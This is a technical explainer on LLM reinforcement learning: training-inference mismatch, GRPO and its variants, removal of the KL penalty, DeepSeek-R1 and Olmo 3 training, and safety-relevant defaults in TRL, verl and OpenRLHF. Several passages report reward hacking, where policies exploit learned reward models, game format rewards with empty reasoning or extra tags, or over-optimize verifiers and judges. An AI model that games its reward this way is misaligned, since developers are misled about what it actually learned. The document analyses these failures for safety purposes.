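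*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation program for verl that reproduces FSDP's probabilities exactly, and compares it with vLLM to test whether the mismatch matters. The first experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on math problems. With vLLM, the reward on training problems began to fall after 280 steps, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. Only the generation program differed, which is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the failure.

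The experiment also shows why correcting the mismatch is awkward. PPO compares the updated policy with the policy that wrote the rollout, but there are now two versions of the old policy's probabilities. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the comparison into two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio } k}$$

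PPO already clips the first ratio. The second, $k$, would be 1 if the two programs computed the same probabilities. Yao and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's loss by $\min(k, C)$, where $C$ is a fixed cap. Both verl and OpenRLHF now support this method, called truncated importance sampling. OpenRLHF can also ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a chosen range.

A fixed cap on $k$ can affect some tokens and not others, even when the training program and vLLM disagree by the same factor in the odds. Suppose the training program gives a token twice the odds that vLLM does. If the training program's probability is 10%, $k$ is 1.9, but if it is 99%, $k$ is only 1.01. A cap of 1.5 would change only the first. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the token becomes more probable, $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training program's probability and $\lambda$ sets the strictness.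 Their method had the highest average score on five math benchmarks for each of the three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

Other methods reduce the mismatch itself. Developers can use a more precise number format, or record which experts vLLM chose and make the training program use the same ones. Hugging Face reported in its survey that no open-source asynchronous library could reuse vLLM's expert choices, though a reader questioned this, and verl's developers presented their version a month later. In May 2026, they also released VeXact, which removes the mismatch completely but is somewhat slower.

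Post-hoc corrections can keep the reward close to that of a run without mismatch. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the VeXact researchers did this by combining truncated importance sampling with a rule that rejected whole responses when too much mismatch had built up. But the thresholds are hard to choose without a mismatch-free run for comparison, and all of these experiments used math problems.

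### Why measured drift becomes less exact

Staleness and mismatch both distort the measured KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\rho$. The code estimates it by averaging $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over the rollouts, which works if $\pi$ wrote them. If a slightly different policy $q$ wrote them, because it was older or ran in another program, the average is instead

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \rho) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

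Suppose there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The generating program chooses the first one 90% of the time, but the training program calculates its probability as 80%. The code would report a drift of 0.33 nats from the reference model, when the true drift is 0.37 for the generating program's policy and 0.19 for the training program's. The two programs' probabilities usually differ by much less, but the KL penalty has the same error because it uses the same log-ratios.

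The VeXact researchers found a related problem with the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy, which developers often watch for signs of instability. In one GRPO run, vLLM generated the responses and the training program recalculated the old probabilities. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the KL estimates stayed almost flat and close to those of the healthy VeXact run. When the researchers used vLLM's recorded probabilities instead, the reward also fell, but the KL estimates rose noticeably.

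The choice of probabilities can therefore determine whether a warning appears. verl supports both approaches, and its *Rollout Correction* guide explains how to add importance sampling to either. To measure drift more exactly, developers would need to sample new text from the current policy and calculate its probabilities with the program that generated it.

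## What does GRPO-style reasoning training change?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is PPO without the value model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. A year later the company used it to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers.

DeepSeek wanted to drop the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the value model is also hard to train for long reasoning, because it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, and later parts of the response may contradict the beginning. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

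### The objective

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt, and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the response gets the same advantage. Token $t$ of response $i$ then contributes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}.$$

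The `min` term limits each update as in PPO, using a probability ratio $w_{i,t}$ for each token. The last term is the KL penalty, where $k_{i,t}$ estimates the drift from the reference model at that token. If response $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, training maximizes, on average over prompts,

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{J_{1,1}+\dots+J_{1,n_1}}{n_1}+\dots+\frac{J_{G,1}+\dots+J_{G,n_G}}{n_G}\right),$$

which averages first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group.

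Take a group of eight responses to a math problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} = +1.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} = -0.58.$$

The update makes every token in the two correct responses more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely. In the TRL code that dongwang218 walks through, the advantages are slightly smaller in magnitude, at +1.62 and -0.54, because PyTorch's standard deviation divides by seven instead of eight.

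If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A policy that solves a problem 25% of the time produces such a group about 10% of the time, but one that solves it 95% of the time does so 66% of the time. As the policy improves, more of its rollouts provide no training signal about correctness.

These groups can still change the policy if the KL penalty is on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 math problems that the starting model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. Without nonzero advantages, the penalty dominated the updates. Many newer recipes discard these groups to save computation, which also removes any pull they had toward the reference model.

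GRPO's main attraction is convenience. In DeepSeek's comparison on math problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, but nearly as well with $\lambda = 1$. This setting controls how far a reward at the end reaches back through the response. dongwang218 estimates that it reaches back about 20 tokens at 0.95, so training on most of a long solution depends on the value model's predictions. GRPO applies the final result to every token, so one slip at the end makes an otherwise good solution less likely.

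### Long wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer responses as training went on. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the increase in length may come from a bias in the training objective.

The bias comes from dividing by the response's length. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of -0.58, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. The penalty per token is -0.0058 in the short response and only -0.00058 in the long one, which creates an incentive for wrong responses to be longer. Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular PPO codebases, where it predates GRPO, and suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining code.

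Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem by giving extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the policy. If only one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 without the division. If four are correct, each gets 1.00, compared with 0.5.

Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero, and found that it wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that the training created self-correction, though it did make the behavior more frequent.

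### Rewards from a verifier

GRPO can use a learned reward model instead of a verifier, as *DeepSeekMath* did. *DeepSeekMath* also explored retraining that model on the policy's latest responses mixed with 10% older data. For reasoning tasks in R1, DeepSeek switched to rewards computed by fixed rules because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models in long training runs, and retraining those models took substantial compute.

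R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or ran test cases on its code. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between special tags. With these rewards, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

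Verifiers work only on answers that a program can check, so developers choose or rewrite problems to fit. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO with open code and data from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, turned every answer into an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$.

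GRPO-style reasoning training takes human judgment out of the reward almost entirely. When a verifier scores only the final answer, offensive text that OpenAI's labelers would have marked down doesn't affect the reward. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, even though this slightly reduced accuracy.

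The policy can also satisfy a simple rule in an unintended way. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model earned its format reward by writing an empty reasoning section followed by an answer. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses just contained extra pairs of tags.

### The penalty moves into the loss

In OpenAI's code, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so PPO can penalize an early token for drift that comes later in the response. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead and penalizes each token only for its own drift. DeepSeek originally did this to keep the advantage calculation simple. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a penalty summed over all the tokens may discourage long responses.

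With $\pi$ for the policy's probability and $\rho$ for the reference model's, the estimate for one token is

$$k = \frac{\rho}{\pi} - \log\frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1.$$

GRPO's penalty on a token is zero when the trained model and the reference model give it the same probability, and positive otherwise. In the worked example from the 2019 code, the comma received a small bonus because it had become less likely than under the reference model. With GRPO, it receives a penalty of $0.062\beta$. The penalty for the word "would", which had become more likely, is $0.165\beta$, down from $0.635\beta$.

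The change also limits how hard the penalty can push. For a fresh rollout, differentiating the objective gives a net push on each token's log-probability proportional to

$$A + \beta\left(\frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1\right).$$

The penalty pushes back by at most $\beta$, however much more likely the policy has made a token. In OpenAI's version, the penalty is $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which keeps growing as the token becomes more likely. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001, while a correct response in the example above has an advantage of 1.73. A penalty this small can't stop the policy from favoring a token that reliably leads to correct answers. It has more effect on tokens that don't change the answer, because their advantages roughly cancel over many rollouts while the penalty always pushes in the same direction.

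### How the penalty disappeared

DeepSeek had already loosened the restraints in other ways. During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, it replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so for the penalty, the policy was never measured against a version more than 400 steps old. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, it also set $\epsilon$ to 10, where PPO typically uses 0.2, so a good token could become 11 times as likely in one round before the limit applied.

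In March 2025 two teams removed the KL penalty. The DAPO team argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the original, but a model learning long reasoning has to move far, so "this restriction is not necessary". Four days later, Liu and colleagues published a more careful argument. They reasoned that a verifier, unlike a reward model, is just as accurate on unfamiliar text, so the policy doesn't need to stay near the reference model. Removing the reference model also saves memory, about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, and might improve results.

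DAPO's argument for removing the penalty is weak, because a policy can move far from its starting point without all of the movement being useful. The experiments don't test the argument either, because the team measured the gain as it added each of the other changes, but not from removing the penalty. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME with DAPO, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding groups of responses that were all right or all wrong. The team also raised the upper limit on updates from 0.2 to 0.28, because the policy's responses were becoming nearly identical and the lower limit let a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% in a round.

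Liu and colleagues' argument holds for errors in a learned reward model. But in 2019 the penalty also kept text coherent and on topic. A verifier checks even less of a response than OpenAI's labelers did, which leaves more for the penalty to protect. R1-Zero was trained with a small penalty and still drifted into mixing languages, which doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

Omitting the penalty soon became common. *AgentMath* (2025) cites DAPO and says that omitting it helps exploration, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) notes only that its objective leaves out the term. In the TRL code that dongwang218 describes, setting $\beta$ to zero also stops the reference model from running, so developers lose their measurement of drift.

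These are the main differences between the methods:

| Method | Models in memory | Source of the reward | Tie to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model, reward model, reference model | Reward model trained on human choices | KL penalty in the reward |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | Preference pairs, with no separate reward | Log-ratios in the loss |
| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Policy, reward model, reference model | Reward model, compared within a group | KL penalty in the loss |
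| DAPO and Dr. GRPO | Policy | Verifier, compared within a group | None |

### Evidence for keeping or resetting it

Some teams found that they still needed the penalty. In the visual-spatial experiments, training easily collapsed without it, and a $\beta$ of just 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers thought the cause might be specific to their task. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty did more than DAPO's techniques to keep responses varied and training stable in long runs. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also links the penalty to how varied responses are, and proposes replacing the usual KL divergence with other measures of distance from the original model.

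On other tasks it made little difference to quality. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, found that responses grew longer without the penalty, but only after translations had improved a great deal.

The most recent comparison suggests that the KL penalty can preserve existing abilities but also limit learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies problems that a policy learns to solve during training and then fails again. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning, two strengths of KL penalty, and replay of the policy's earlier successes. On coding problems, the starting model could already solve nearly everything within 64 attempts, and the stronger penalty preserved most of this ability but sharply limited further improvement. On math problems, both penalties limited learning, and the policy still forgot more than it did with replay. The paper concludes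 that a fixed reference model is better at preserving abilities the reference model already has than those the policy learns later.

For safety, that may be the more important half. A model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests before its reasoning training starts, so a fixed reference model could help preserve those refusals. These experiments measured only math and coding, so this is a guess.

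Resetting the reference model is a compromise. The *Scaling Up RL* team found that the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and slowed learning, so it periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. This allows further progress, but it also weakens the original constraint. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, then after $n$ rounds that policy is proportional to

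$$\rho\,e^{nr/\beta},$$

which is the same as a single round with the penalty divided by $n$. In the earlier example of two continuations scoring +1 and -1 with $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy favors the better one by 55 to 1 after one round and by about 3,000 to 1 after two.

Real training doesn't reach the best policy each time, and the path it takes seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference model with keeping it fixed and shrinking $\beta$, which should lead to the same policy. With a learned reward model, shrinking $\beta$ worked better than keeping it constant, but resets worked better still. The researchers attribute this to each reset keeping the policy near responses that the reward model had already scored accurately.

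### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

R1-Zero was good at math but a poor assistant, winning only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore started again from the same base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same way.
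2. GRPO with verifiers and the reward for staying in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions sampled from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.
4. GRPO for another 1,700 steps, with verifiers for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for general requests. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

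Stage 4 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the choices by judging each pair four times. For the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

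However, DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and used only the matching score. The safety model would therefore not have penalized a harmful response to a prompt in the helpfulness set.

The last stage raised R1's AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6% to 92.3%. Its AIME score rose by less than two points. The ArenaHard result may overstate R1's quality, because DeepSeek had used DeepSeek-V3 with ArenaHard's judging instructions to pick the preferred response in each training pair. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and recommended adding an external system to control risks.

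### Preference pairs without anyone's preference

AI2 trained its Tülu 3 models in a simpler order in 2024, with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same stages for AI2's next models. For RLVR, AI2 trained the smaller models with PPO and the 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and a $\beta$ of 0.1, which is a hundred times the value used for DeepSeek-R1.

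Olmo 3 Think, AI2's later reasoning model, keeps the order but uses DPO to improve reasoning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Earlier developers had mostly used preference training to match human values. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took the chosen response from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They assumed that the larger model's response was better, without comparing the two. The results support this for reasoning. Imitating the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the two models helped.

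The approach makes less sense for safety, because the larger model's response to a dangerous request is not necessarily the safer one. Safety datasets supplied about 6% of the DPO prompts and about 4% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The RLVR stage covered math, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

Ettinger and colleagues give scores for the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage:

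| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The safety score rose at every stage, including RLVR, which had no KL penalty according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Removing the penalty therefore does not always damage a model's safety training. But AI2 gives no matching result with the penalty on, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have helped.

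### Judges and rubrics

Many requests have no single correct answer for a program to check, so developers have brought back learned judges, sometimes with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. Another language model checks which criteria the response meets, and the code adds up the points.

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other medication and 2 for not inventing a dose. A response that meets the ambulance and dose criteria scores 7 out of 10, and GRPO compares that score with those of the other responses in the group. Developers can read in the rubric what the score is supposed to measure, which they can't do with a reward model trained on pairs, and they can add a criterion about harm without collecting new labels. But a model still grades the response on each criterion, and the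 policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 as a simple judge to choose examples for R1's third training stage. The model received a question, a reference answer, a response and written definitions of "correct" and "incorrect", and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Choosing examples once gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit the judge than thousands of reinforcement learning steps would.

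Olmo 3 also uses a language model's judgments as rewards for general chat during reinforcement learning. This weakens the case for omitting the KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues' argument relied on a verifier that stays accurate however far the policy moves, and a learned judge may not. AlpacaEval's judge is a language model too, so a rising score there could mean that the policy gives better answers or that it has learned to produce answers such judges rate highly.

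## Which safety-relevant parts are still in the libraries people use?

TRL and verl both leave the KL penalty off by default, so anyone who copies TRL's introductory GRPO script trains without a reference model. Most of the other safety-relevant parts are also still in the code, but users have to switch them on or supply something themselves.

The table grades each of the seven parts in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and AI2's open-instruct research code. The open-instruct grades rely on the recipes AI2 published for its OLMo models, which show the settings used to train a real model.

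| Part | Grade | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of human labels | Gone | Libraries start from finished datasets |
| Learned reward models | Rewritten | TRL and OpenRLHF train them; verl can load one but leaves it off |
| KL penalty and reference model | Optional | Off by default in TRL and verl; on in OpenRLHF's main PPO example |
| Separate harm objectives and safety data | Optional | Users can add a harm score, but no built-in setting enforces a limit on harm |
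| Sample logging, alarms and ways to stop a run | Optional | GRPO users must turn on sample logging; the alarms mostly concern training stability |
| Safety evaluation during training | Optional | Users must supply the safety test |
| Reproducible recipes | Rewritten | verl and AI2 publish full recipes |

No part earns the grade "still runs", because OpenAI's own code needed substitute data and one particular hardware setup even in 2023.

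### Labels arrive as finished files

Current libraries start with choices that people have already made. The reward-model command in OpenRLHF's documentation reads a dataset with one column of chosen responses and one of rejected responses. Those columns are enough to train on, but they don't record who made each choice or how confident that person was. OpenAI's 2020 comparisons often included a confidence rating.

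CarperAI's labeling tool, CHEESE, has no successor for text in these libraries. The closest equivalent is verl-vla, a tool for training robots that verl's developers announced in August 2026. It collects data with people in the loop and trains on it, using both simulators and real robots. Robot training probably needs people present anyway, while someone training a chat model can download preference pairs.

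### What the default KL settings do

These are the starting points for someone who follows the documentation:

| Library | KL coefficient | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | 0 | Not loaded |
| Unsloth, GRPO | 0 | Not loaded |
| verl, GRPO or PPO | Off; 0.001 for GRPO once turned on | Not loaded |
| OpenRLHF, main PPO example | 0.01 | Loaded |
| open-instruct, as AI2 used it | 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2; none for Olmo 3 | Loaded for OLMo 2 only |

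The 0.01 in OpenRLHF's row comes from an example command and may not be the library's default. To run GRPO, a user would change that command's advantage setting and request several rollouts per prompt. These changes leave the penalty on, but setting its coefficient to 0 removes it. The documentation describes that choice as "No reference model".

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains TRL's choice of 0 for $\beta$ by citing the studies that trained well without the KL penalty. TRL now records the KL divergence from the reference model only when $\beta$ is nonzero. An early version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed this GRPO metric without that condition. Someone who wants to measure the divergence with almost no penalty could set $\beta$ to a tiny value such as 0.000001, but would have to keep the reference model in memory.

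PPO's other restraint, the clip on each update, also has no effect at TRL's default settings. By default, TRL makes one update per batch of rollouts, so the policy being updated is the same one that generated them, and the probability ratio that the clip limits is 1. The remaining restraints are a low learning rate and a cap on the size of each gradient, neither of which limits the policy's total drift.

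verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, sets the switch for the KL loss to false, with the comment "True for GRPO" beside it. verl's developers evidently expect GRPO users to turn it on, but the algorithm is a separate setting, and a user who changes only that setting gets no KL penalty. The penalty is also off for verl's default algorithm, PPO with a value model. A user who turns on the PPO version may want to check its strength, because the sample configuration gives a coefficient of 0.005 and the explanation below it gives 0.001.

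verl still includes an adaptive KL controller like OpenAI's, with the same horizon of 10,000, but a fixed coefficient is the default. The controller also works only on a penalty inside the reward, as in the 2019 code. GRPO users who put the penalty in the loss get a fixed coefficient, so they can't ask verl to hold the policy at a chosen distance.

For users who do turn on the penalty, TRL has an option, off by default, that loosens it further. Every 512 steps, this option replaces the reference model with a blend of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. After three updates, or 1,536 steps, the original model contributes only 6.4% of the blend ($0.4^3$).

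Defaults also spread from one library to another. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the same default $\beta$ of 0 as TRL, the library it builds on. A user who copies the introductory script in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gets no penalty, but a DeepSeek-R1-style example there overrides the default with a $\beta$ of 0.001, which applies a weak one.

### PPO moves to TRL's experimental folder

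Hugging Face replaced TRL's original PPO trainer with a rewritten one. By December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the company had moved the new trainer from TRL's stable code to the experimental folder.

The trainer still works much as OpenAI's loop did. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. By default, the trainer prints sample responses and their scores during training. In a test on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's output 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised fine-tuned model. This trainer has TRL's most cautious defaults, but Hugging Face doesn't promise to keep it.

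Hugging Face left out the adaptive controller when it rewrote TRL's PPO trainer. An early version of TRL turned it on by default, but the current PPO settings offer only a fixed coefficient. Hugging Face based the new trainer on its 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, which also fixed $\beta$ at 0.05. The developers most likely omitted the controller because they copied the method they had reproduced, not because anyone had decided it was a bad idea.

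The PPO guide gives risky advice on judging a training run. It calls the reward after the KL penalty "the ultimate objective of the RLHF training" and tells users that this number should keep rising if training is working. In the 2024 reproduction, the two failed 1-billion-parameter runs scored higher on this measure than the successful ones. The reward should rise in a working run, but users also have to read the samples.

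### Reward models and preference pairs

Support for reward models has lasted better than support for PPO. TRL's reward-model trainer is in the stable part of the library, and Hugging Face lists an experimental trainer for models that score individual steps of reasoning. OpenRLHF also has a reward-model trainer. verl can load a finished reward model, but its feature list doesn't include training one.

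Whether reinforcement learning uses a reward model depends on the setup. In TRL, a GRPO user can pass the trainer the name of a reward model, a Python function, or a list containing both. The introductory example uses a function that checks math answers. By default, verl computes rewards with a function and keeps the reward model off, but its example for `full_hh_rlhf`, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, turns one on. OpenRLHF's main PPO example loads a reward model.

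The three libraries also share a format for reward models. TRL and verl both expect the standard form that Hugging Face's Transformers library uses for classifiers, and OpenRLHF recommends naming the model's final layer so that Transformers can load it that way. A safety team could in principle train one reward model with OpenRLHF and test it in all three. The team would need to check the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, because a reward model may score text inaccurately if the markup differs from that used in training.

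Support for training directly on preference pairs varies more. Hugging Face compared the libraries in March 2026:

| Library | Training on preference data |
|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, SimPO, IPO and others |
| OAT | DPO, SimPO, IPO and XPO |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL |
| OpenRLHF | DPO only |
| torchtune | DPO only |
| verl, PRIME-RL and PipelineRL | None |

The comparison slightly understates what two of the libraries support. OpenRLHF's DPO script also covers IPO and cDPO, a version of DPO that allows for mislabeled pairs. verl's developers list self-play preference optimization among their recipes, and VeRL-Omni, a sister project for models that handle images and sound, supports DPO. Still, a team that does its reasoning training in verl will usually need a second library for ordinary DPO on text, while open-instruct covers both.

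TRL's long list is also less secure than it looks. ORPO and CPO, for example, are still experimental.

### Safe RLHF and a limit on harm

In 2023 Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (PKU) published Safe RLHF, a version of PPO that keeps harm below a limit instead of combining it with helpfulness in a single score. Labelers compare each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and mark whether each response is safe. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $r$. The harm comparisons and safety labels train a cost model $c$, which gives harmful responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

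The policy then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the highest average cost the developers will accept. The code handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm. Ignoring the KL penalty, each response earns

$$r - \lambda c.$$

When the average cost of recent rollouts is above the limit, the code raises $\lambda$. When it is below, the code lowers $\lambda$.

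Suppose a dangerous request gets two responses. The first is detailed and harmful, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. The second is a polite refusal, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the harmful response earns 2 and the refusal earns 1.5, so training favors the harmful one. As harmful responses become more common, the average cost goes over the limit and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.67, the refusal earns more. At 1, the refusal earns 2 and the harmful response earns 1.

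Like OpenAI's adaptive KL controller, this method lets the developer choose the outcome while the code finds the coefficient, but here the outcome is the level of harm. Dai and colleagues applied it to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, over three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and helpfulness ratings rose. The method limits only average cost, though, so a policy can stay within the limit while giving a few very harmful answers. It also relies on a learned cost model, which the policy can exploit like any other learned model.

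The documented GRPO settings in TRL and verl don't include Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier, $\lambda$, and none of the algorithms OpenRLHF lists uses one. The HybridFlow paper described Safe RLHF as a five-line addition, so verl's design could accommodate it. TRL users can partly reproduce the method by supplying a harm score as a second reward with its own weight, but this weight acts as a fixed $\lambda$ and won't increase during training if it is too low.

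By default, TRL adds the two rewards and then compares the totals within each group, so the reward with the larger spread tends to decide which response training favors. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 1 for each. The totals are 5 and 2, so training favors the less safe response, and a developer could mistake that for a considered trade-off. TRL can instead put each reward on a common scale within the group before adding them. The first response then gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, the second gets the reverse, and they tie.

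A closer port to GRPO would not be difficult. A TRL reward function is ordinary Python and can store a value between batches, so it could measure the average cost, adjust $\lambda$ and return $-\lambda c$ as the harm reward. Anyone training on several GPUs would have to keep $\lambda$ the same on all of them.

### Safety data in the example commands

OpenRLHF's example command for training a reward model uses a dataset called `preference_dataset_mixture2_and_safe_pku`, which appears from its name to be a general mixture of preferences with PKU's safety data added. This is probably the most effective safety default in any of these libraries, because a user who copies the command trains on safety comparisons without having to think about it.

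OpenRLHF's example command for training a reward model saves the model in a local folder, but its example command for PPO loads a ready-made reward model, `Llama-3-8b-rm-700k`, from Hugging Face. Someone who runs both commands as printed will train a reward model on safety data and then not use it. Even with the path corrected, the safety data goes into the same single score as everything else, with no separate safety score.

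The examples on TRL's package page use general chat, preference and math datasets, but AI2's Olmo 3 recipe included some safety data in the stages before reinforcement learning.

### Logs and planned warnings

GRPO already generates a lot of text, so showing some of it to developers takes almost no extra work. TRL's GRPO trainer records prompts and responses only if the user turns this on, and then does so every 10 steps. verl has a setting for how many responses to record when it tests the model, and the default is 0.

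By default, TRL's GRPO trainer records a set of averages: response length, rewards and their spread, how varied the next-token predictions are, how many groups give no training signal, and how often the clip takes effect. All of them would probably have looked normal during a run with OpenAI's sign-flip bug.

A user can do much better with a few lines of code. TRL lets a reward function add columns to the table of responses, so a user could record a classifier's harm score next to each response. OpenRLHF's reward functions can also send extra measurements to the log.

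In March 2026, Hugging Face announced a plan for TRL to interpret its own logs and print warnings that a beginner, or an AI agent running the training, could act on. It gave three examples:

| Problem | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The GPU is using only 34% of its memory | Increase the batch size from 4 to 16 |
| Rewards within a group are almost identical | Revise the reward function so that scores vary more |
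| The clip ratio is outside 0.8–1.2 for 43% of updates | Lower the learning rate |

None of these warnings concerns the model's behavior, and the second could mislead someone. If a policy has learned a trick that always earns full marks, all eight responses in a group score 1 and the spread is zero. The warning would report a lost training signal, but the more important problem is that the policy is exploiting the verifier.

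Hugging Face also wants TRL to detect when a policy is collapsing, "over-optimizing the verifier" or drifting away from familiar text. The last two are close to what a safety team would want to detect, but TRL's current defaults don't collect the data for them. Drift is hard to measure without a reference model, and detecting over-optimization requires evaluating the responses with something other than the verifier.

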